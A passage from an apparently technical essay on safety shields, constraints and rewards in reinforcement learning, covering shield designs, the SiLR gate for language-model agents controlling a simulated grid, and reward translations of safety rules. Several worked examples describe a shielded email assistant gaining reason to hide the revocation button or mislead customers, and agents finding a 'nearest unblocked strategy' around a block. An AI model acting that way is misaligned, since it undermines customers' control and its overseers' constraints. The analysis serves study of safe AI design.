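Heck and colleagues prove that once a rule allows some risk, there is in general no single most permissive shield. Somebody has to choose which acceptable behaviour to give up, and the 0.5 limit doesn't help with that choice.

They propose several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations it does not observe, so it would block the dangerous action in both rooms. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and adds up the risks the agent has taken. Once the total exceeds the limit, it permits only the safest actions. It blocks very little, but its safety guarantee is weak. A third kind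 starts out safe and gradually permits more, based on records of what agents have tried to do. The behaviour it ends up permitting can depend on which requests came first.

### After a violation

The value function of the safety game is 0 everywhere outside the winning region. This hardly matters for a car that is already falling, but it does matter for a power grid with the rule that no line may ever carry more than its rated load. If two lines are overloaded, the trace is already a bad prefix, so a shield built only from this rule gives relieving them the same value as overloading ten more.

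*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with language-model agents that control a simulated grid. Each episode starts with overloaded lines, and the agent needs several actions to bring them all back within their limits. Before an action takes effect, a program tries it on a copy of the simulator, and a gate admits or rejects it based on the result. After a rejection, the agent can propose another action, with up to three proposals in each of eight steps.

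The study compares rules for the gate. One admits only actions that end all the overloads at once. Another adds up the overloads and admits an action if the total rises by no more than a small allowance. A third admits an action if it overloads no new line. The gate that Zhou and colleagues recommend also checks every line already overloaded, and rejects the action if any of these overloads grows by more than about 5 per cent.

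The main experiments used the language model Qwen3-14B. The table shows how many episodes ended with no overloads, first in three selected scenarios and then in all 24. For the gate that uses the total, the table shows results with a 5 per cent allowance, which performed best.

| Gate | Three scenarios | All 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 of 21 | not reported |
| All overloads must end at once | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
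| Total overload | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new overloaded line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No new overloaded line, and none much worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The zeros in the second row are almost guaranteed by the design, because every scenario needs several actions and this gate never admits an intermediate one. Comparing 9 recoveries with 21 also makes the total look worse than it does across all the scenarios, where it works 80 per cent of the time. The 24 scenarios were selected from 600, most of which were trivial, needed only one action or had no full recovery that a conventional planning program could find.

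Total overload fails as a test because it can drop even when one line gets much worse. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units. An action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. A gate that uses the total accepts this action, and the agent can then get stuck in a state from which it finds no way to continue. If the gate rejects the action, the agent has to look for another. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a gate as part of the search, since its rejections help determine where the agent ends up.

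They also prove that no other single score would solve the problem. Their recommended gate compares states line by line, so it doesn't rank two states when one has a worse overload on line A and the other on line B. Any single score has to rank such a pair or call it a tie, so a gate that uses the score will admit at least one change that makes some line worse.

In a separate test with 42,410 unsafe actions, the recommended gate admitted none. Gates with a single score admitted between 41 and 54 per cent, and the gate that only checks for new overloads admitted 63 per cent. The recommended gate's result is less impressive if "unsafe" mostly means adding or worsening a violation, since the gate forbids exactly that. The results also depend on perfect predictions, which the simulator can make because the grid is itself a simulation, but forecasts for a real grid would sometimes be wrong. The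 tolerance matters too, since growth of 5 per cent per step could leave a line 48 per cent more overloaded after eight steps.

The recommended gate does not require the agent to end the overloads. If the load on the grid stays constant, an action that changes nothing makes no line worse, so the gate always allows it. Zhou and colleagues tested attacks that tell the agent to stall in this way, and they count such an attack as contained if it does no further damage. The rule "never make any line worse" is again a prohibition, but on changes rather than states, and the aim of ending the overloads comes from the agent.

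However, they also turned the same comparison into a reward for training, which required weights of 0.6 for ending overloads, 0.3 for reducing the remaining ones, and a penalty of up to 0.3 for making one worse. A smaller model trained with this reward recovered without any gate in 14 of 15 new scenarios, compared with 9 before training. The gate needed no weights because it could leave pairs of states unranked. For the reward, they had to decide how much relief on one line makes up for damage to another, the kind of trade-off that designers of constraints hoped to avoid.

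### Which shields pass the test

A monitor that replaces forbidden actions with the null action is the only kind of shield that fully qualifies as a constraint without a goal. It has to recognise forbidden actions, but it doesn't need to predict their consequences. It works only for rules that an agent can't break by doing nothing.

A preemptive shield built from a safety game passes if "choosing" means picking one permitted action over another, but fails if "choosing" includes ruling out actions because of their consequences. When only one action is permitted, ruling out the others is the same as picking it. The same applies to a post-posed shield that uses a fixed or nearest replacement. A post-posed shield that picks the safest replacement fails under both definitions.

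Probabilistic shields fail more clearly, because they need a graded forecast for each action, and most compare actions with each other at some point. Zhou and colleagues' gate looks only one step ahead and never picks an action, but it evaluates each proposal by its predicted outcome.

Failing the test does not make a shield dangerous, because it can plan only with the actions and events in its model. The water tank's shield can use only a valve. But if the model included people, money and other machines, the same computation would permit any action that kept the rule from being broken, and if only one action did, it would force the agent to take it.

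## Can a safety property be rewritten as a reward?

In the third of the four meanings from the introduction, a constraint is goal-free if it assigns no score to outcomes. Anyone can turn a safety property into a score by giving utility 1 to every trace without a bad prefix and utility 0 to every other trace, even though the property itself seems to assign none. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it satisfies the property. For example, an email assistant that breaks the revocation rule in 2 per cent of its runs has an expected utility of 0.98.

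This translation works for every safety property, but it is of little use for training on its own, because an assistant that never does anything already scores 1. Designers therefore combine the rule with a reward for the task. Reinforcement learning also usually sums discounted rewards from each step instead of scoring whole infinite traces. Both changes affect what the agent ends up doing.

### The price of a violation

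Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that adds 10 to its return but carries a 1 per cent risk of breaking a safety rule. The designer subtracts a penalty K for a violation. Taking the shortcut changes the expected return by 10 − 0.01K, so the robot avoids it only if K is more than 1,000.

If the violation comes 500 steps after the shortcut, discounting shrinks the penalty. With γ at 0.99, the penalty counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its size, or about 0.0066, and K has to be more than 10 / (0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The result depends heavily on details that a designer may not know:

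| Risk of a violation | Delay | γ | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | any | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | none | any | 10,000 |
| 1% | 500 steps | 0.999 | about 1,650 |
| 1% | 500 steps | 0.99 | about 152,000 |

The rarer the violation, the larger the penalty has to be, because the penalty must imitate a rule that allows no risk at all. With any finite penalty, the robot will still risk a violation when the gain is greater than the expected penalty. At K = 1,000, for example, it will take a shortcut worth 11.

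Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out a penalty that is large enough in general. Their setting is a finite MDP without discounting, in which every run ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. The penalty is

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. D is the longest average time a run can take under any policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices matter. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. With a larger penalty than this, every optimal policy minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards are.

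Like the calculation for the shortcut, the formula divides the most the agent could gain by the smallest extra risk it could run. If each step earns between 0 and 1, runs last at most 10 steps on average and C is 0.01, the penalty is again 1,000. But if two routes are equally safe, C is zero and the formula gives no answer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty fails, but a smaller one sometimes works in their own four-state example. The formula is therefore better read as giving a sufficient penalty, not necessarily the smallest one.

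Choosing an enormous penalty can slow learning. In the paper's experiment with a grid that contained lava, small penalties led the agent into the lava, but large ones made it learn more slowly. Calculating D and C in advance requires the transition probabilities, so the agent instead estimates the penalty from its experience as it learns. The estimate changes the agent's behaviour only after the agent has entered an unsafe state, which is acceptable in a simulation.

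*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) needs less information because it assumes that every unsafe action leads to a violation within a known number of steps H. After a violation, the agent receives a penalty k at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, k must exceed 1/γᴴ − 1 for the worst safe course to score higher than the best unsafe one. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 for H = 10 and about 151 for H = 500. The assumption excludes cases like the robot's shortcut, which leads to no violation 99 times out of 100.

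### One reward for every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a designer can choose the rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. The designer knows the states, the actions and which atomic propositions are true in each state, and wants every policy that maximises the return to also maximise the probability of satisfying the property. Alur and colleagues prove that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward achieves this for all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the full history. They write out the proof for "eventually reach b" and note that it is easy to modify for safety properties.

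Suppose a robot has to choose one of two places to stay forever. Entering the first carries a 1 per cent risk of an immediate violation, but no risk after that. The second is safe to enter but carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 at every step, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. The first place satisfies the safety property with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0. With a reward of −1 for a violation and a discount factor γ of 0.99, however, the expected return is −0.01 for the first place and about −0.001 for the second. A robot that maximises expected return therefore chooses the second place, because the violation there will probably happen very late and so be heavily discounted.

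Raising γ far enough would reverse the robot's choice, but lowering the risk per step would then reverse it again. A large enough penalty exists for any single finite environment in which some policy never breaks the rule. This is because, once the state includes the monitor's state, there are only finitely many simple policies to compare, and each one that can break the rule has a fixed, nonzero chance of doing so. However, no single penalty is large enough for every environment the designer might face.

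Discounting causes this problem, and Alur and colleagues avoid it by using the limit-average reward, the long-run average reward per step. The agent receives 1 at every step until a violation and 0 afterwards. Over an infinite run, the average is 1 if no violation occurs and 0 if one does, however late. The expected average is therefore exactly the probability of satisfying the property, as it is with the 0-or-1 utility.

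Such a reward needs memory because it depends on whether the agent has already broken the rule. A reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards, can provide this memory, and a safety property's monitor can serve as its automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that reward machines with limit-average rewards can represent every LTL formula, including those that are not safety properties.

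The same work shows that rewards without memory, which ignore the past, are not enough. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever gets the same score under such a reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit has no effect on a long-run average.

Limit averages are an awkward way to reward a task, however, because they ignore every finite delay. Replying to a customer after a million steps gives the same average as replying at once. And if the designer adds a task reward to the safety reward, the agent can again gain by risking a violation. Suppose that breaking the rule lowers the reward by w on every step from then on. A shortcut that raises the average task reward by g and has a probability p of breaking the rule still increases the expected average reward whenever g is greater than p × w.

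### Learning that something never happens

Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn to obey the rule. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies a standard guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC algorithm samples the environment and, with high probability, produces a policy close to the best. The number of samples may grow with the number of states and actions and with the accuracy and confidence required, but it must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

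They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a trace always determine whether the trace satisfies it. Most prohibitions are not finitary. For example, "never reach state q" has no such H, because the agent could always reach q after step H.

The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent waits in a state where it can choose between two actions. One action leads to a harmless state with probability p and the other leads to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is the dangerous one. Until the agent has seen itself leave the waiting state, it can do no better than guess. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, it needs at least

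log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples if p is 1 per cent, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since nobody has told the agent what p is, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

The production-line goal from an earlier section, "make 100 units within 1,000 steps", is finitary, so an agent can learn it with a PAC guarantee. The prohibition "never send after a revocation" has no such guarantee, which oddly makes it harder to learn than the goal, at least by this standard.

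Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties as a class, and they trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. An agent can safely repeat a risk-free action forever, but if the action carries even a slight risk each time, repeating it forever is certain to cause a violation. A tiny error in the agent's estimate of that risk can therefore make the worst policy look like the best. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future, but for the same reason they can't represent the property exactly.

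These theorems assume that the agent knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can learn with a guarantee if it knows the smallest nonzero probability in its environment. An agent whose rule covers only the next 100 steps can also do so. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that reaches the best policy in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes. A shield computed from a safety game avoids the difficulty because its designer supplies an abstraction that lists everything that might happen. The email assistant can obey the revocation rule without learning about its environment, since it can stay silent. The results matter most for rules about the state of the world, where the agent has to find out which actions are dangerous.

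### Rules that a reward cannot express

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and chooses rewards to get Bob, a learning agent, to do it. She can define the task by listing the acceptable policies. A reward function then expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are.

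"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a discount factor that the task's designer doesn't choose. It also covers tasks defined by ranking policies or finite trajectories.

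One of their examples has the same structure as a common rule in accounting. Suppose an assistant assigns each payment to Ann or Bob to prepare, and then to Ann or Bob to approve, and the rule is that nobody may approve a payment that they prepared. Let x_A and x_B be what the assistant earns for giving the preparation to Ann or to Bob, and y_A and y_B what it earns for the approval. The two acceptable assignments have to earn the same maximum M:

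x_A + y_B = x_B + y_A = M

Adding these gives (x_A + y_A) + (x_B + y_B) = 2M. The two forbidden assignments therefore earn 2M in total, so either both earn M or one earns more than M. No choice of rewards makes only the two acceptable assignments optimal.

The accounting rule is a safety property, and an idle assistant can't violate it. Its monitor only has to store who prepared the payment. If the state includes this fact, the designer can subtract 1 when the same person also gets the approval. The proof works only because the state leaves out a fact the rule depends on. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. A reward can express that rule too if the state includes the agent's first move.

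Some of their other counterexamples are less troubling. In one, the acceptable policy differs from a forbidden one only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they produce the same outcomes. This is right for a safety property, since both policies produce the same traces.

A memory doesn't remove every obstacle, though. Abel and colleagues also prove that Alice may be able to express a task with a different reward function in each of several environments but not with one reward function for all of them. If she doesn't know which environment Bob will be in, she may be unable to choose the right rewards. The robot's designer had the same problem with the size of the penalty.

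Temporal logic, in turn, can't express some objectives that a reward can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when the policies and the environment are deterministic, an LTL formula can only sort policies into two groups, those that satisfy it and those that don't. It therefore can't rank three delivery routes from best to worst, as a reward can.

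### Limits and priorities

A designer who doesn't want to choose a penalty for violations can set a limit instead. In a constrained MDP, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and it maximises its expected return while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit d. If the cost is 1 the first time the agent breaks the rule and 0 at every other step, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a violation.

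With d = 0, a constrained MDP comes very close to a safety property, because it excludes every policy that has any chance of breaking the rule. Discounting does no harm here, since a discounted cost is zero only if the chance of a violation is zero at every step. With d above 0, it limits only an average. A robot with d = 0.01 may crash in one run out of every hundred, and if it saves its crashes for the most profitable occasions, so much the better for its return. (The probability thresholds in the previous section have a similar effect.)

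Training programs often handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ. They maximise

expected return − λ · (expected cost − d)

and raise λ while the agent is over the limit and lower it while the agent is under. The multiplier is a penalty, but the program adjusts it, so the designer only has to choose d.

The right λ, once training has found it, does not always work as a fixed penalty. For example, if the shortcut gains 10 at a risk of 1 per cent and d is 0.005, the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut half the time. But the robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,000 and never takes it if the penalty is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000, it has no reason to prefer half the time over any other frequency.

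*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a mathematical example. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c · sin x, where c is a fixed penalty, never gives this answer. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where cos x is largest.

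In practice, constrained methods don't always keep within their limits. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared two of them, with d set to 0, to their own penalty method in a simulation where a simple robot has to avoid obstacles. They report that the robot often collided with obstacles under the constrained methods. The comparison may favour the penalty method somewhat, because they changed the simulation so that every collision ended the run, as their theory requires. They conclude that designers should look for better rewards instead of adding constraints, since a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function. However, a designer who writes a safety property at least doesn't have to choose numbers.

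Another option is a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the rule and uses the return only to break ties. No gain in return can then justify a violation, but this also rules out taking even the smallest avoidable risk. For example, if a robot can always make a collision slightly less likely by waiting a little longer, it never sets off.

A lexicographic order also makes the rule the agent's main objective. Suppose the email assistant's mail server occasionally releases a message late, possibly after the customer has revoked access. The rule G(revoke → G ¬send) holds on every trace where nobody revokes access. If the assistant maximises the probability of compliance and is already committed to sending some messages, it could therefore gain by hiding the button that revokes access. An agent that maximises the 0-or-1 utility has the same incentive. The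 monitor from the earlier sections doesn't create this incentive, because before a revocation it allows every message and does nothing else.

### Values instead of verdicts

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) give safety properties scores in *Quantitative safety and liveness*, replacing the verdict on a trace with a value, such as a cost or a response time. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) develop the theory further in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*. They call a property a quantitative safety property if, whenever the claim "this trace has a value of at least v" is false, some finite prefix of the trace is enough to refute it. When the values are ordinary numbers, this means that for each v, the traces with a value of at least v form a safety property in the usual sense.

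The shortest response time in a trace is a quantitative safety property, because a single response after 3 seconds permanently refutes a claim that the shortest time is at least 5 seconds. The average response time is not, because later responses can always change it. Like ordinary properties, every quantitative property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, and the value of a trace is the smaller of the two parts' values.

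Boker and colleagues also prove that discounted sums are quantitative safety properties, and the return that a reinforcement learning agent maximises is a discounted sum. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If the first two rewards are 0, the return can't exceed 8.1 whatever happens later, so these two steps are a bad prefix for the property "the return is at least 9".

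The translation also works in the other direction. A designer can turn "earn at least 90 per cent of the maximum" into a safety property without mentioning a deadline, because discounting makes late rewards nearly worthless and so acts as a deadline. The do-nothing test detects this case, provided that doing nothing earns no reward.

### Was it an objective all along?

If every safety property corresponds to a utility function, one could argue that a constraint is just an unusual kind of objective. Moral philosophers have had the same debate about duties and rights for decades.

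In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways rights can matter. One person might aim to minimise the total number of rights violations. If a mob will kill and burn until somebody is punished for a crime, he might frame an innocent man, because one violation is better than many. Another person might treat rights as side constraints on his actions, so he may not frame the man whatever the mob does. The constraint restricts how he may pursue his goals and isn't one of them.

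Nozick saw that giving infinite negative weight to "my violating a right" could turn the constraint back into a goal. He called such manoeuvres "gimmicky" and thought a careful definition should exclude them. The 0-or-1 utility is one such manoeuvre. For a safety property, his distinction is between forbidding the assistant to send a message and asking it to minimise the number of forbidden messages. Suppose a faulty script is about to send a thousand messages after a revocation, and the assistant could stop it by sending one itself. An assistant that minimises the total would send the message, but one that obeys a side constraint wouldn't.

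Other philosophers take the manoeuvre more seriously. To "consequentialise" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best available outcome. James Dreier's *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) argues that this is possible for familiar theories of duty if the ranking may differ from person to person. For example, my ranking can treat my killing one person as worse than your killing five, while yours does the reverse. For Dreier, whether a theory gives everyone the same aims matters much more than whether it is stated in terms of duties or outcomes.

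Whether a safety property restricts one agent's acts or sets a shared aim depends on its atomic propositions. "The assistant never sends a confidential file" concerns only the assistant's acts, while "no confidential file ever leaves the company" gives everyone who accepts it the same aim. A designer can write either as a utility function, so she can't tell which kind she has from the existence of a utility function.

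Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, defends the programme for a different reason. He doubts that bringing about the best available outcome could ever be wrong, but he also wants to keep common-sense duties. Ranking outcomes relative to the agent lets him do both. Two theories with the same verdict on every act can still differ in why an act is wrong. Breaking a promise may be wrong because of how its outcome ranks, or the outcome may rank low because breaking a promise is wrong.

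The monitor for the email rule and a planner with that rule as its utility function compute different things. The monitor looks up the current state in a three-state table and blocks the message or lets it through. The planner searches its possible courses of action for one that makes the formula true. The two may behave identically in every test. If someone then gives the agent control over customers' account settings, the monitor's table stays the same, but the planner has new ways to make the formula true, such as removing the revocation button.

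Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) replies to the whole programme. It argues that a definition of consequentialism that counts every theory as consequentialist rules nothing out, and it proposes a stricter one. Under this definition, a consequentialist theory must use a single ranking for all agents. It must never make every available act wrong, because at least one act is always best or tied for best. Its verdicts in different situations must also be consistent with one ranking. The paper then describes theories that violate each condition.

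Safety properties can break the first two. Suppose a company runs two assistants, each under the rule that it must not send anything after a revocation. In one situation, the first assistant can either send a message itself or let the second one send it. In another, the second assistant chooses between the same two outcomes. Each has to choose the outcome in which the other sends the message, so no single ranking of the outcomes fits both choices. The designer needs a separate utility function for each assistant. Dreier would accept this, but Brown would not count it as consequentialism.

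The second condition fails for the car that is two units from the cliff at speed 3. Accelerating, braking and keeping its speed all take it over the edge, so the rule forbids all three. Under the 0-or-1 utility, all three have the value 0, so they tie for best and an agent that maximises this utility may take any of them. The translation therefore permits actions that the rule forbids. This can't happen before the first violation if the rule passes the do-nothing test, because the null action is still allowed.

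Brown's conditions are stricter than an engineer needs, because an agent can be dangerous even if nobody else shares its utility function. Dreier's conditions are so loose that a rock satisfies them, with a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for anything else. Most people would not conclude that the rock has an objective. If a matching utility function were enough to make something a goal-seeker, no constraint could be goal-free, and the email monitor would be no different from an assistant that hides the revocation button to keep its rule true.

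## What does a shielded agent maximise, and does it learn to work around the shield?

The email monitor has no objective, but the assistant it monitors may well have one. The fourth meaning of "goal-free" in the introduction was that a constraint leaves the agent's own objective unchanged. We can check this claim precisely for agents that learn from rewards, because Alshiekh and colleagues describe how a preemptive shield changes the agent's MDP.

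### The same rewards, but fewer actions

The shielded MDP has a state (s, q) for each combination of an environment state s and a shield state q, such as "Open" or "Revoked" for the email rule. In state (s, q) the agent can choose only from the shield's list A(s, q). Every action on the list has the same reward and the same effects as before. The best return that the agent can expect from there is

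V(s, q) = max over a in A(s, q) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, q′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q′ is the shield's next state. Without the shield, the maximum would run over all actions, and nothing else would change.

A shielded agent seeks the highest return among the policies that the shield allows. This return is never higher than the best unshielded return, and the two are equal if some optimal policy never uses a blocked action. A faulty shield can lower the return for no benefit. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that a shield that is only approximately right may discard actions that were both safe and optimal.

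Because the shielded MDP is an ordinary MDP, any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions to this argument:

- The agent has to see the shield's state as well as the environment's. An assistant that sees only today's inbox can't tell whether a customer revoked access last month, so the same proposal sometimes sends a message and sometimes doesn't. For a rule like "never hit a wall", the environment's state is usually enough, and the agent doesn't need to know that it has a shield.
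- A post-posed shield has to choose its replacements in a way that stays the same over time. The choice may be random, but the probabilities must not change.

Könighofer and colleagues repeat the second condition in their 2025 review and extend it to preemptive shields. They also recommend shields that adjust their risk threshold as the agent improves. The convergence argument doesn't apply while that threshold is still changing.

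The fourth claim is true in a narrow sense, then, because the shield doesn't change the rewards. This also means it doesn't fix any flaws in them.

### The second-best plan

Suppose a company rewards its email assistant for every customer who renews a subscription. The assistant can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Expected return | Allowed by the revocation rule? | Wanted by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
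| Keep sending reminders to customers who have revoked access | 10 | no | no |
| Send every customer fifty reminders on the first day, before anyone revokes access | 9.5 | yes | no |
| Answer customers' questions well | 6 | yes | yes |

The assistant learns the first plan without a shield and the second plan with one. The shield works perfectly, since no message goes out after a revocation, but it reduces the assistant's reward by only 0.5 and brings the assistant no closer to the plan the company wanted.

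Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a designer blocks the highest-scoring plan because it is unwanted, the next-highest is often a close variant that the block doesn't cover. This makes sense if both plans exploit the same flaw. The reward counts renewals but doesn't measure how customers feel about the messages, so plans that pester people tend to score well.

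This pattern does not always hold. If the assistant had no way to send fifty reminders in a day, the best permitted plan would be to answer questions, and the shield would have solved the company's problem. If it can send them, the company could add a second rule that limits it to one message per customer per day, but the assistant might then earn 9.2 by hinting in each message that cancelling is difficult. The company gets the plan it wants only after it has blocked every plan that scores above 6, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a more capable assistant will find more of these plans.

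The company could also fix the reward. If it subtracts 4 for complaints about too many reminders, the second plan's score falls to 5.5 and the assistant prefers to answer questions. The first plan might still score above 6 after a similar deduction, because customers who have revoked access may have stopped reading the reminders and complaining about them. In that case the company needs both the better reward and the shield. Engineers can work on safety and performance separately, but they still have to design the reward carefully.

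### A reason to prevent revocations

A shield can also make an agent's return depend on something that previously didn't affect it. Suppose that each message gives the assistant a reward of 1, that γ is 0.9, and that the customer revokes access with a probability of 0.05 after each step. Without a shield, the assistant keeps sending after a revocation, and its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

With the monitor in place, the assistant earns nothing after a revocation. Its expected return V before a revocation satisfies

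V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V

which gives about 6.9. Now suppose that the assistant can spend one step hiding the button that revokes access, and that it sends nothing during that step. The customer may still revoke access before the button disappears, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55. That is more than 6.9, so hiding the button pays. Without the shield, the same plan would be worth 9, which is less than the 10 that the assistant gets anyway.

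The agents in the previous section hid the button because compliance was their objective. This assistant hides it for a different reason: with the monitor in place, a revocation reduces the reward it can get, and compliance is not part of its objective. A reward-maximising agent behind the monitor therefore has a new reason to influence what the customer does. In this sense the fourth claim is false, because the monitor changes which states of the world the agent has reason to bring about, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged.

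The company can forbid the assistant to hide the button, and an idle assistant would comply with that rule too. But the assistant could still discourage revocations in other ways, such as giving vague answers about where the button is. Whether a real agent would learn any of this depends on which actions it has and which it tries during training.

### Who gets the credit for a corrected action?

Many learning agents keep a Q-value, or estimated return, for each action in each state. Suppose such an agent proposes action a, a post-posed shield executes a′ instead, and a reward r follows. The agent can record r for a′, the action that was executed, but it is less clear what it should record for a. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two answers.

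The first is to punish the proposal. The agent records a negative reward for a, so it learns to avoid a without ever having broken the rule. However, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions, because the agent may never have tried some of them during training. The size of the punishment also matters. Suppose a car's reward is −3 for braking hard, which is uncomfortable for passengers, and −1 for an unsafe proposal. The car records −1 for proposing to accelerate and letting the shield brake, but −3 for braking by itself, so it may learn to leave the braking to the shield.

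The second answer is to record the replacement's reward r for the proposed action a as well. When the car from the earlier section is at distance 2 and speed 1, the shield blocks accelerating. Suppose it always substitutes keeping the same speed. Proposing either action then leads to the same movement and reward, so their Q-values are equal and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. Its final policy may well include accelerating towards the cliff, which does no harm as long as the shield replaces that with a safe action.

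With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. This is clearest with the second method, because the agent never has to learn which actions are unsafe.

An agent that submits a ranked list of actions can learn more from each step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four Q-values at once, three for the rejected actions and one for the action the shield executed.

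In their review, Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the executed action, because a shield that overwrites actions without telling the agent disrupts the link between the agent's choice and its reward. They treat penalties for risky actions as optional. Preemptive shields avoid this problem by giving the agent a list of allowed actions, so the action it chooses is the one executed, but the agent learns nothing about the actions left off the list.

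If a designer adds a post-posed shield to an agent that has finished training without one, the agent doesn't maximise its return in the shielded MDP. It follows the policy that was best without the shield, and the shield intervenes at the last moment. In the example with the three plans, the assistant would spread its reminders over many weeks, and the shield would block most of the later ones. The assistant might get a return of 4, less than either permitted plan would have given. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that post-posed shields may force an agent into safe but suboptimal behaviour. Most of them interfere as little as possible, and by the time they intervene, a better route may no longer be available.

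### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. The first was a pair of grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It earned a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. In the smaller grid, 9 cells by 9, the robot was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the larger one, 15 by 9, it was not allowed to hit a wall or another robot that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one.

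Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards in these grids, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals found the best path. Robots that proposed one action at a time, or that were punished, learned a worse path. In the smaller grid, the robot trained with a large penalty and no shield also did worse than the alternatives and never reached the maximum reward.

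In the second experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. It earned a reward for each step in the right direction, and was penalised and restarted after a crash. The only information the shield needed was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car improved but was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shielded car, which was not punished for corrected actions, learned faster and never crashed.

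The third experiment used the submarine game Seaquest. The learning program, a neural network, received only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.

For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy use depend on the water level, with several local minima where an agent could get stuck. They trained agents with the standard algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa, each with and without a shield. All four agents found an optimal policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner.

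These results are mostly learning curves. They support the claim that a shield need not slow learning, at least in small environments that its designers understand completely (the shield's abstraction of the grid worlds was exact). They provide no evidence about the nearest unblocked strategy, because in every task, such as completing a clockwise lap, the reward matched what the designers wanted. The experiments also did not test the trained agents without their shields.

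Later demonstrations gave similar results. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a grid with a second drone, which was modelled in the shield as trying to cause a collision. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent needed a fraction of the training time and never collided. According to the review, shields also sometimes slow learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

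### Taking the shield away

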